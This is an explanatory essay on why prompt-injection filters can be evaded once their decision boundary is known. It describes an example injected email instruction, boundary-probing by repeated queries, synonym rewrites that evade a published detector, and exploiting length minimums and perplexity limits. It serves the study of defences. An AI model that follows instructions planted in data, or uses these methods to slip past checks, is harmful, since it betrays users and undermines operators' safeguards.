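# Why single-mechanism defences against prompt injection are easy to evade once the decision boundary is known

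## What is prompt injection, and how do filters try to stop it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), in which text from an untrusted source makes the model carry out instructions that its user or operator did not give. An LLM is a program that continues text, and developers steer it with instructions in ordinary language. David C dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Attacks can do more harm now because developers have since connected models to email, web browsers and company files, and a model with such tools can send messages or delete files as well as write text.

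Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. One email, from a supplier, contains an ordinary price list and a sentence instructing any software that processes the message to put it at the top of the summary and call it urgent. If the assistant does so, even though the worker never asked for it, the injection has worked. The harm here is slight, but an email could also carry an instruction to forward an attachment.

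Many developers therefore place a check between the email and the model. A check is any component that accepts or blocks a text. A system has a single-mechanism defence if its whole security rests on one check or one kind of signal. Munirathinam (2026) claims in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that an attacker with access to the decision boundary, the dividing line between the texts a check accepts and those it blocks, can systematically evade any such defence. The strength of this claim depends on what the check computes and what counts as evading it.

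### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. An application that summarises email builds this sequence by joining the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the emails end to end.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack as follows. A model f receives an instruction i joined to the data d it applies to, written i ‖ d. The model completes the user's task when its output f(i ‖ d) is a correct response to i. The attacker adds a second instruction i′ to the data, so that the model receives i ‖ d ‖ i′, and the attack succeeds when the output is a response to i′. In the inbox example, i is the request for a summary, d is the mail, and i′ is the supplier's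 extra sentence.

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares this fault to one in the old telephone network, which carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new standard in the 1980s, Signaling System 7, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the typed text apart from the command, so the database engine cannot interpret it as one.

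Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. David C points out that a database handles commands and stored values differently, while a model only ever predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also traces many of the security problems of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the software-security project OWASP, still called the problem unsolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

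Model developers tag each part of a model's input as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to use text from tools without following instructions in it. The supplier's email would arrive under a tool tag. But the tag is itself just text in the input, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer where a text comes from more by how it sounds than by how the developer has labelled it. If a sentence in an email sounds like a user's request, the model may therefore treat it as one.

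### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The supplier's email is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides the instruction in material that the model reads for a task. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and listed several ways to deliver such text. An attacker can leave it on a public web page for a search tool to retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail, or trick users into pasting it into the assistant themselves. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system in any of these cases, and the person harmed is usually a user who has done nothing wrong.

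In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the instruction into the application's own input box. An example would be the office worker trying to make the assistant ignore its operator's standing instructions, perhaps to reveal its confidential system prompt. The worker would then be the untrusted source, and the attack would harm the operator.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in its aim: a user tries to make a model break its own rules, for example by producing dangerous information that its developer trained it to withhold. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. That definition fits indirect prompt injection best. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people often say "prompt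 injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and the two overlap because an injected text can contain a jailbreak. Some products and tests also treat them together, so a figure for "prompt attacks" may cover both.

### Where the check sits

With a check in place, the inbox request runs as follows:

1. The worker asks for a summary.
2. The application fetches the emails through its mail tool.
3. The check examines each email and accepts or blocks it.
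4. The application joins the accepted emails to the instructions and passes the whole sequence to the target model, which is the language model that does the user's work and that the attacker wants to redirect.
5. The target model writes the summary.

Other systems check what the user types, which makes sense against direct injection but would miss the supplier's email. To block text, the application may drop it, ask the user for clarification, or cut out the suspicious portion and pass on the rest.

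Researchers call this approach detection-based. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, contrasts it with prevention-based defences, which aim to keep the target model on its task even when an injected instruction reaches it. Developers might, for instance, put delimiters around the emails or train the model further to ignore instructions inside them. A check doesn't change the target model, so the model processes any attack that passes the check as it would with no check.

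Two separate systems therefore process the supplier's email. For the attack to succeed, the email has to pass the check and still redirect the target model.

### Rule filters

A rule filter blocks text that matches fixed patterns or exceeds a fixed statistical limit. The patterns may be keywords or regular expressions, which match any string of a given form, such as one word followed closely by another. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a typical filter that runs before the target model and looks for known attack phrases, repeated commands and odd syntax. It combines the matches into a threat score and blocks or cleans the text if the score exceeds a preset value. In the inbox example, such a filter would search the supplier's email for wording that earlier attackers have used. Rule filters are fast, and anyone who can read the rules can see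 why the filter flagged an email.

The commonest statistical limit is on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, with p as the probability that the model gives each token in its place, the formula is:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the previous ones, while a string of unrelated fragments has high perplexity. The limit is useful because some automated attack methods produce such strings, which look like gibberish to a person. It does not measure what a text means, so the supplier's sentence would not stand out, because it is normal English.

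### Classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples that gives each text a score for how likely it is to be an attack. Its developer collects attacks and harmless texts and labels each one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until the labelled attacks score high and the harmless texts score low. When a new email arrives, the classifier splits it into tokens, converts them into numbers and passes these through the layers of a neural network. What comes out at the end is a single raw number, h(x), for the whole text x. In a classifier with two outcomes, a standard function squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1:

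s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h(x)))

A raw value of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and large positive values give scores close to 1. The score is a probability only in a loose sense, because it reflects the mixture of texts in the training set, which may be quite different from the texts in an office inbox.

Meta's Prompt Guard is a well-known example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the original version as a small language model of 86 million parameters, trained further to detect jailbreaks and indirect injections as separate classes. Meta now directs developers to its successor, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has an 86-million-parameter version for several languages and a 22-million-parameter version for English. Such filters are far smaller than the models they protect because a check that runs on every email must add little cost or delay.

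### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say whether a text contains an attack. The developer needs no labelled examples, only a written question. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used a prompt that asks for a plain "Yes" or "No" about the text a tool returns. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes a judge that gives a verdict with a confidence score and receives only a shortened version of each text, to limit time and cost. A judge that answers only yes or no also produces a score, which is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes".

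The judge's prompt would contain the question followed by the supplier's email. A capable model may well recognise that a price list should not contain instructions for software, however the supplier words them. But the judge, too, receives its instructions and the suspect text in one stream.

In a less obvious variant, known-answer detection, the developer gives a language model a simple task with a known answer, such as repeating a certain string, and attaches the suspect email. The developer then checks the output for the string rather than asking the model for a verdict. If the string is missing, something in the email has probably diverted the model.

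Building a rule or a judge takes little work. Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis, presenting Meta's open-source toolkit LlamaFirewall, note that any developer who can write a regular expression or an LLM prompt can add their own scanner.

### Threshold and decision boundary

All three kinds of check give each text x a score s(x) and compare it with a threshold t that the operator chooses. The check blocks x when s(x) ≥ t and accepts it otherwise. The decision boundary is the dividing line between blocked and accepted texts. For a simple keyword rule, the score is 1 if the pattern matches and 0 if it does not, with t = 1. For a classifier, the score can take any value between 0 and 1, and many operators leave t at 0.5.

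Two rates describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of attacks that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The table applies three thresholds to eight emails with invented scores.

| Email | Attack? | Score | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt order to the assistant | yes | 0.97 | block | block | block |
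| Order in a long footer | yes | 0.81 | block | block | block |
| Supplier's price list with the extra sentence | yes | 0.55 | block | block | accept |
| Order phrased as an office memo | yes | 0.34 | block | accept | accept |
| Newsletter about prompt injection | no | 0.62 | block | block | accept |
| Colleague's instructions for a new starter | no | 0.41 | block | accept | accept |
| Meeting invitation | no | 0.08 | accept | accept | accept |
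| Delivery notice | no | 0.03 | accept | accept | accept |
| **Recall** | | | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | | | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Raising t lets the newsletter through but also the supplier's email, while lowering it enough to catch every attack also blocks half the harmless emails. No value of t classifies all eight emails correctly, because some harmless emails score higher than some attacks, and only a better score function could change that.

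In practice, the false positive rate firmly limits how low t can be set. At a rate of 1%, an office that receives 1,000 harmless emails a day would lose ten of them. Jia and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms frustrate users, create work for human reviewers and can lead an organisation to abandon the check. They also object to studies that report only the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. In the table, the attack scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.81, but this figure doesn't show how many emails the office would lose at its chosen threshold.

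### Static tests, adaptive attacks and success rates

Recall is always measured on a particular set of attacks. A static test uses a fixed set, written without regard to the defence under test. It takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and measures how well the check handles attacks already in circulation.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of how a particular defence works or responds to design or revise the attack. A supplier whose email fails at t = 0.5 can rewrite it and send it again, and anyone who knows where the boundary is can tell which rewrites bring the text closer to being accepted. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can be fairly tested only against adaptive attackers with ample computing power. This view comes from cryptography and computer security, where analysts assume that the adversary knows the system's design. Because an adaptive attacker chooses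 texts that score low, a check with 75% recall on a static test won't necessarily stop three out of four adaptive attacks.

The usual measure for either kind of test is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Published figures differ in what they count. Suppose an attacker sends twenty emails in each of ten scenarios, and exactly one email works in each scenario. The attack success rate is 5% (10 out of 200) if every email is counted separately, but 100% if the count is of scenarios in which any email works. The second figure is often more informative for security, because an attacker may need only one success.

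Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Some count any attack that evades the check, while others require that it also redirect the target model. Zhan and colleagues, for example, count a success only when the model uses the tool that the attacker named. An email can pass the check and still have no effect on the summary, so the evasion rate alone may overstate the danger.

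### Levels of access

What an attacker can learn about a check depends on their access to it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for attacks on a model, and the same levels apply to a check.

- **White-box access** gives the attacker the check's full internals, including its parameters. The attacker can calculate how a change in the input would alter the score.
- **Score access** lets the attacker submit texts and see the number that comes back, such as 0.55 for the supplier's email.
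- **Label-only access** reveals the final verdict, block or accept, and nothing else.

NIST calls attacks at the lower two levels score-based and decision-based, and classes both as black-box attacks. It also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

The supplier may start with less access than any of these. Someone who emails a stranger and never sees the summary does not even learn the filter's verdict. But if the operator uses an openly released classifier such as Prompt Guard, the supplier can download the same model and examine it with white-box access, though they may not know which threshold the operator chose.

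## Why does knowing a filter's boundary help an attacker?

Munirathinam writes that "any single-mechanism defense can be systematically evaded" by attackers who have access to either the decision boundary or a model's gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the score. He infers this from two sets of experiments, in which Zhan and colleagues broke eight published defences and Nasr and colleagues broke twelve. A sample of that size can't establish a claim about every possible defence, so the claim is a generalisation that needs testing. The argument behind it has five premises, and a defence may be an exception if one of them doesn't hold for it.

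Let A be the set of texts that redirect the target model, and B the set of texts that the check accepts. An attack works only if its text is in both sets, so a perfect check would leave no overlap between them. The premises are:

1. One instruction has very many wordings, so A is large.
2. The check and the target model process text differently, so the edge of B does not follow the edge of A.
3. The operator cannot shrink B much without blocking harmless text.
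4. The operator fixes the defence before the attacker acts.
5. The attacker can learn where B lies.

Given premises 1 to 3, A and B probably overlap. Premises 4 and 5 mean that the attacker has the time and information to find a text in the overlap.

### A boundary with two features

Suppose a check reduces every text to two numbers between 0 and 1, called a and b, and computes the score

s = 0.6a + 0.4b

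with a threshold of 0.5. A text at (0.8, 0.4) scores 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64, and the check blocks it. A text at (0.5, 0.4) scores 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46 and passes.

An attacker who knows the formula can work out the smallest change that gets the text past the filter. If b stays at 0.4, a has to fall from 0.8 to below about 0.57, a reduction of 0.23. Lowering b alone would take a larger reduction of 0.35, from 0.4 to below 0.05. But if each unit cut from a weakened the attack twice as much as a unit cut from b, lowering b would be better, because the damage to the attack, measured in units of b, would be 0.35 rather than 0.47. An attacker who sees only that the first text failed can't make this comparison, and might waste effort on a feature that hardly affects the score.

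But the attacker writes words, and the check computes a and b from them. The calculation is useful only if some text has the new values of a and b and still redirects the target model. Deleting the supplier's extra sentence from the price list would also lower the score, but it would leave an ordinary price list. The formula describes set B completely but contains no information about set A, so the attacker has to test separately whether the meaning has survived the change.

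### Many wordings of one instruction

Research on translation shows roughly how many ways there are to say the same thing. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had annotators build networks of equivalent English translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. The annotators typed alternatives for short phrases and combined them into longer ones. When the researchers merged all the annotators' networks, the median sentence had 21 billion to 850 billion translations, depending on the language and merging method. Even these networks missed some translations that an independent translator had produced.

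However, two texts that mean the same to a person may affect a model differently. Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, so A may hold only a fraction of the possible paraphrases. The premise can still hold if that fraction is very small. If one in a million of 21 billion wordings redirected the target model, the attacker would still have 21,000 to choose from.

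A large A is not enough to defeat a check, because the check does not have to list every wording. It could in principle detect what the wordings have in common, which is that they direct the model to do something the user did not ask for. The second premise is about whether real checks do this.

### Two systems that process the same text

Network security had this problem in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system searches a copy of a network's traffic for signs of known attacks. To do this well, it must predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet, a small unit of data. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that this prediction can fail. For instance, most operating systems discard a packet with a faulty checksum, but some older ones accept it, and the monitor may have no information about which kind it is protecting. An attacker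 who knows of such a mismatch can send traffic that the monitor and the recipient reconstruct as different messages. The researchers tested four of the most popular products and found all four vulnerable to every attack they tried.

A check on prompt injection also has to predict how another system will respond to a text. A small classifier may miss an instruction that a much larger target model can interpret, and a judge that receives a shortened email doesn't process the same text as the target model. Any such difference can leave texts that pass the check but contain an instruction the target model still follows.

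Using the target model as its own judge would remove some mismatches, such as a language that only the larger model can process. But the judge would still have a different task, and often less context. Whether an email's request to delete a file is an attack depends on what the user asked for, and a check that receives only the email lacks that information. The premise of a mismatch is weakest for a check that uses the same model and receives both the same text and the user's request. Such a check may still make mistakes, but for other reasons.

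### The cost of blocking more

An operator who cannot find the overlap between A and B could try to remove it by accepting fewer messages, but in the table of eight emails, the threshold that caught every attack also blocked half the harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in real detectors. Many of the texts that succeeded in their tests were not obviously harmful, especially out of context, and the researchers argue that a detector could not flag such texts without producing significantly more false positives.

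In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) trained a spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting spam through, and the filter missed 94, 124 and 165 spam messages, respectively. No spammer was adapting to the filter at this stage, so the extra misses came entirely from the greater weight on legitimate mail.

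The premise depends on what the application has to accept. A form field that should contain only a date can reject everything else, and B is then so small that it probably contains no attack. An office inbox has to accept instructions, because colleagues send them to each other all day. A better score function would still help there, and nothing in the argument rules out large improvements. However, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies on a model's output, no program can block every violation and pass everything else, though the proof does not show how often errors occur in practice.

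### The defender moves first

The title of Nasr and colleagues' paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, refers to the fourth premise. An operator has to choose a check and a threshold before the email arrives, while the attacker can study that choice before writing it.

Dalvi and colleagues modelled this order of moves as a game. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight for how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message when the weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer knows all the weights. Too much editing would stop his advertisement from selling anything, so he looks for the least damaging set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. He makes them only if he would lose less from the damage than he would gain from getting through.

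In one version of the game, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and the number of spam messages the filter missed rose from 94 to all 481. In another version, which is closer to prompt injection, the spammer had to preserve the message's meaning and could only replace words with synonyms from a dictionary. The filter then missed 408.

A known boundary need not stay useful to an attacker for long, because defenders can change the filter in response. In the same experiment, the researchers built a second filter that checked whether each incoming message might be a disguised version of a likely spam message. When the spammer added words, misses fell to 93, slightly fewer than the original filter had missed with no adversary, and the new filter blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer used synonyms, the recovery was only partial, with 164 misses.

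These results rest on the generous assumption that the second filter knows the spammer's costs and that he is still playing the best strategy against the first filter. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting in the version with added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, the retrained filter stopped counting those words as evidence of legitimate mail, he switched to others, and the first set became useful to him again. Frequent retraining can shorten each period of weakness, but the filter is still fixed before each message arrives.

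### What the attacker can know

The fifth premise comes from military cryptography. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six principles for a good cipher system. The second, as Petitcolas (2023) translates it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that the system must not require secrecy and the enemy must be able to steal it without causing trouble. The modern version is that only the key should be secret. Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system".

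Munirathinam makes a similar assumption for prompt injection. His attacker has the defence's source code, thresholds and published test results, but not information specific to one installation, such as its record of earlier suspicious messages from each sender.

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule for designers, explains why an operator should not count on an attacker's ignorance, though it doesn't show that every attacker knows the system. Petitcolas generalizes that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A cipher meets this standard because its users can change a leaked key in moments. A filter's boundary is harder to keep secret and to replace, because it is spread over the whole model, every verdict reveals a little of it, and replacing it may mean training a new classifier.

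### Blind repetition and feedback

An attacker who knows nothing about the boundary can still try many times. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of passing the check, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tries passes is

P(n) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63% for 100 tries and 95% for 300. A check that stops 99% of attempts would therefore let a patient attacker through most of the time. Passing the check is only half the task, though. If half the texts that pass also redirect the target model, the chance per try falls to 0.5%, and 100 tries give about 39%.

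The figures of 63% and 95% are only illustrations, and the true chance could be much lower, because real tries are not independent. Most checks return the same verdict each time for the same text, so sending one email 300 times is no better than sending it once. Variants of one email tend to fail together because they share most of their features. In the extreme case, where 1% of attackers have a text that always passes and the other 99% have only texts that always fail, the chance of success stays at 1% after any number of tries. Operators can also react to repetition. In Munirathinam's test of a "fatigue" tracker, ten suspicious messages that scored just below the threshold caused the tracker to block a later message from the same source that would normally have passed.

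Feedback can make it much higher, because the attacker can use each result to choose the next try. In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker sees only "block" or "accept", keeps b at 0.4, and wants to know how far a must fall. The filter blocks a text with a = 0.8 and accepts one with a = 0. By repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary, the attacker can narrow the interval from 0.8 to less than 0.01 in seven tries. If the attacker saw numerical scores and knew the formula was linear, two well-chosen tries would be enough to calculate the weight of a exactly.

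### Learning a boundary from its verdicts

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how far this method could go with many features. They objected that Dalvi and colleagues had assumed the spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter, which real attackers rarely have. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it accepts, and can submit others to see the verdict. The aim is to find an accepted message nearly as good as the attacker's ideal one, without necessarily learning the whole boundary.

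Their main theorem concerns linear classifiers, which block x when w · x > T, where x is a list of n feature values, w holds a weight for each feature and T is the threshold. The cost of a message x is its weighted distance from the ideal message x*:

cost(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|, with every cᵢ > 0

By the theorem, if features can take any real value, then for any ε > 0 the attacker can find an accepted x whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two starting messages.

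The proof gives a procedure that the attacker can follow. The attacker changes the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must therefore have some weight. Halving the interval, as above, then gives a point very close to the boundary. From there the attacker moves each of the other features until the verdict flips again, and learns the feature's relative weight from the distance it moved. The easiest way across the boundary is to change the single feature with the most weight per unit of effort, for the same reason that lowering a was the shorter route in the two-feature example.

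Many spam filters record only whether each word is present or absent, which makes their boundary harder to map in one respect. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. They also proved that, when all changes are equally acceptable to the attacker, the attacker can find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again using a polynomial number of queries. An attacker who can't map the boundary may therefore still evade the filter with few changes.

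The assumptions limit what these theorems imply about prompt injection. The attacker must know the features and be able to set them to any combination of values, and the researchers acknowledge that turning such a combination back into a real object can be difficult. The filter must also stay the same and answer consistently. The researchers left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would still help after retraining. Most importantly, the classifier must be linear, while those now used against prompt injection are neural networks. For an arbitrary rule, the result can fail completely. For example, if a filter accepts only two messages and the attacker has the less useful one, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

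They also tested the method on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker could add or remove words from a dictionary of 23,000. Against a naive Bayes filter, the median successful run changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. Against a maximum entropy filter, another linear type, it changed 10 words and took 119,000 queries. When the attacker was limited to the 1,000 most common words, the median query counts fell to about 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude runs that never found a starting point, which were 16% of all runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the maximum entropy filter.

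A supplier who sent a customer 10,000 emails would attract attention, but could test the filter privately by subscribing to the same email assistant. Lowd and Meek's spammer does something similar, sending his trial messages to his own account behind the victim's filter. They add that they designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse, and that an attacker with some knowledge of spam would need far fewer queries. The method may also work on filters that aren't linear. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that they could closely approximate a language model guardrail's decisions from its observed inputs and outputs.

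### Ten detectors of altered images

The clearest early test of this argument on neural networks used images. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017 several research groups had given up on labelling such images correctly and were building detectors to reject them. Such a detector resembles a filter in front of a target model, because the attacker has to fool both systems with one input.

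In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial examples against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that a detector existed. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knew how the defender had trained it but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

One of the detectors was a network trained to put adversarial examples into a class of their own. On images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks by the unaware attacker, which were not designed to avoid detection. The fully informed attacker succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration than against an undefended network. The third attacker trained a substitute detector on separate data, attacked that, and submitted the resulting images to the real detector. This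 worked 98% of the time.

Another detector took its input from the inner layers of the classifier it was protecting, so the two shared much of their processing. The informed attacker defeated it too, with changes that remained invisible on small colour photographs. This suggests that a mismatch between systems is not the only source of evasion.

In a third case, a statistical test separated altered digits from normal ones very well, but the researchers found that it was detecting a by-product of the attacks. The borders of the original images were almost always pure black, and the attacks had left faint marks there. An attacker could avoid leaving these marks, and the difference disappeared on the colour photographs. A signal like this can appear in nearly every known attack even though none of them needs it to work.

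The detector that held up best ran the classifier many times, with different parts switched off at random, and rejected images on which the answers varied. At first, it still caught 60% of Carlini and Wagner's informed attacks. A redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time, but on the colour photographs it needed about five times as much alteration as an attack on an undefended classifier, though still too little to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. The attacker knew the method but could not know the random choices in advance, so the fourth premise held only in part.

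How well this carries over to text is uncertain, because words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. But text also gives the attacker more freedom. An altered photograph has to look like the original, whereas the supplier can rewrite the whole email as long as the target model still follows the instruction in it.

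## How do rule filters fail?

A rule filter checks the wording of a text, not its purpose. Suppose the office adds a pattern that blocks any email with "top" within a few words of "summary". It blocks the supplier's price list, but also a manager's request to put the sales figures at the top of the quarterly summary. If the supplier asks for the same placement in other words, the pattern no longer matches, although the target model receives the same instruction. The operator can add a pattern for each new wording, but these cover only phrasings that someone has thought of, and Dreyer and Marcu's annotators found billions of ways to phrase a single sentence.

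A rule filter's decision boundary is its list of rules plus any threshold. Anyone who has the list can work out whether an email will pass before sending it, and anyone who has the code can run it on their own computer, where the operator never sees the failed attempts. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed thousands of queries to find a way past a spam filter, while someone with a published rule list needs none. Many filters are open source, including Munirathinam's prompt-shield. Keeping a list private probably helps only a little, because rule writers start from well-known attack phrases that an attacker can also look up.

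### Attacks that nobody had adapted

Rules also miss many attacks written by people who knew nothing about the rules. Munirathinam switched off prompt-shield's other detectors and ran its patterns alone on three public benchmarks that he had not used to design the tool. The first is a set of attack templates by Liu and colleagues, the second comes from the vulnerability scanner Garak, and the third, InjecAgent, consists of malicious text in the results of a model's tools.

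| Benchmark | Attacks | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 200 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Garak | 5,968 | 3,294 | 55.2% |
| InjecAgent | 2,108 | 1,796 | 85.2% |
| **All three** | **8,276** | **5,218** | **63.0%** |

Detection rates depended more on the type of attack than on the benchmark. The patterns caught about 92% of explicit overrides, which tell the model to abandon its instructions, and about 99% of attempts to extract private data, which tend to contain web addresses or account identifiers. They caught only about 37% of subtle indirect injections, such as the supplier's sentence, where the instruction looks like an ordinary request.

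The overall figure of 63% depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Garak supplied 72% of them, including some attempts to elicit toxic language, which the patterns were never meant to catch and always missed. Munirathinam infers that pattern matching has a structural ceiling of 35% to 45% on subtle injections. His results for that group range from 11.7% to 75.4%, so 37% looks more like one rule set's average than a limit on all rule sets. Because he scanned the texts without passing them to a target model, the test doesn't show how many of the 3,058 missed attacks would have worked.

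On two other datasets, the same patterns caught 978 of 1,000 entries to Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge but only 1 of 60 attacks in a collection by the company deepset. Munirathinam attributes the difference to wording, since most LLMail-Inject entries are direct overrides and most deepset attacks are paraphrases. An operator who had tested the filter only on LLMail-Inject would have expected it to stop nearly every attack.

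### Two detectors with published blind spots

A rule can allow for changes in wording. One of prompt-shield's detectors adapts a method that biologists use to find related DNA or protein sequences despite mutations. It aligns each incoming text with 187 stored attack phrases. An identical word adds 3 points, a listed synonym adds 2, and a mismatch or gap subtracts 1. Suppose the detector divides the total by the highest possible score and flags any text that scores above 0.6. If an attacker replaces all four words of a stored phrase with listed synonyms, the text scores 8 out of 12, or 0.67, and the detector flags it.

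Adding this detector to the patterns raised the deepset attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60. It also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts that use words common in attacks. An ordinary request to see the instructions for something could score high enough to trigger the detector.

The detector's synonyms come from a table of 15 word groups, which is public along with the rest of the code. Munirathinam rewrote 20 override attacks with synonyms from outside the table, and a script confirmed that no listed word remained. The detector had caught 19 of the original attacks but caught none of the rewritten ones.

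Munirathinam also tested a detector that looks for changes in writing style, on the theory that an injected instruction has a different author from the text around it. It measures nine features, such as average word length and the share of capital letters, in overlapping windows of 50 tokens, and raises an alarm when neighbouring windows differ too much. Because these measurements are unreliable on short texts, the detector skips any input below a minimum length. It caught all 20 attacks that placed a short instruction inside about 250 tokens of harmless text. When he removed the harmless text, the inputs fell below the minimum and the detector caught none of them, though the tool's other detectors still caught them.

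The samples are tiny, and the same person built the detectors, wrote the attacks and judged whether the rewritten attacks kept their meaning. He reports no test of whether the rewritten attacks still redirect a target model. The results were also nearly certain in advance, since a detector that skips short texts cannot catch a short attack. They confirm that each published detail reveals a real gap, but they don't measure how hard the gap is to exploit in practice. For example, a supplier whose price list runs to several pages could exploit the minimum length only by dropping most of the list.

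The style detector also failed on attacks that weren't designed around its settings. Munirathinam generated 50 business documents from templates and inserted instructions into 30 of them, in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. The detector caught none of the 30 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. He had tuned it on attacks in capital letters, which stood out from ordinary business prose.

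### Perplexity as a one-number rule

A perplexity filter uses a single threshold instead of a list of phrases and blocks any text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Researchers proposed it to catch the gibberish that attack programs tend to produce when they search for tokens that make a model misbehave.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two versions of a perplexity filter. One computes the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other takes the highest perplexity among windows of ten tokens. The researchers set each threshold at the maximum for a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so none of those requests would trigger the filter. Both versions caught every gibberish attack.

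The windows can matter because ordinary text dilutes a short run of gibberish. Suppose, for example, that an email has 200 tokens of ordinary prose, with an average log probability of −3 per token. Its perplexity is e³, or about 20. Adding ten gibberish tokens at −10 each changes the average to −700/210, or −3.33, and raises the perplexity of the whole email only to 28. A window that contains just the gibberish has a perplexity of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which a filter can easily detect.

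Now suppose the supplier instead adds a fluent 20-token sentence with an average log-probability of −3.2 per token. The perplexity of the whole email stays at about 20, and that of a window inside the sentence is about 25, so no practical threshold separates the email from normal mail.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against jailbreaking, found that a perplexity filter missed fluent attacks. The filter raised no alarm on any of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The audit attributes this more to how people deploy the filter than to its design, since the filter does work on the kind of attack it was built for.

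Lowering the threshold would mostly flag harmless text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which considers perplexity filters for emails that Google's Gemini model retrieves, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. The product codes in the supplier's price list would therefore be more likely to trigger the filter than the injected sentence.

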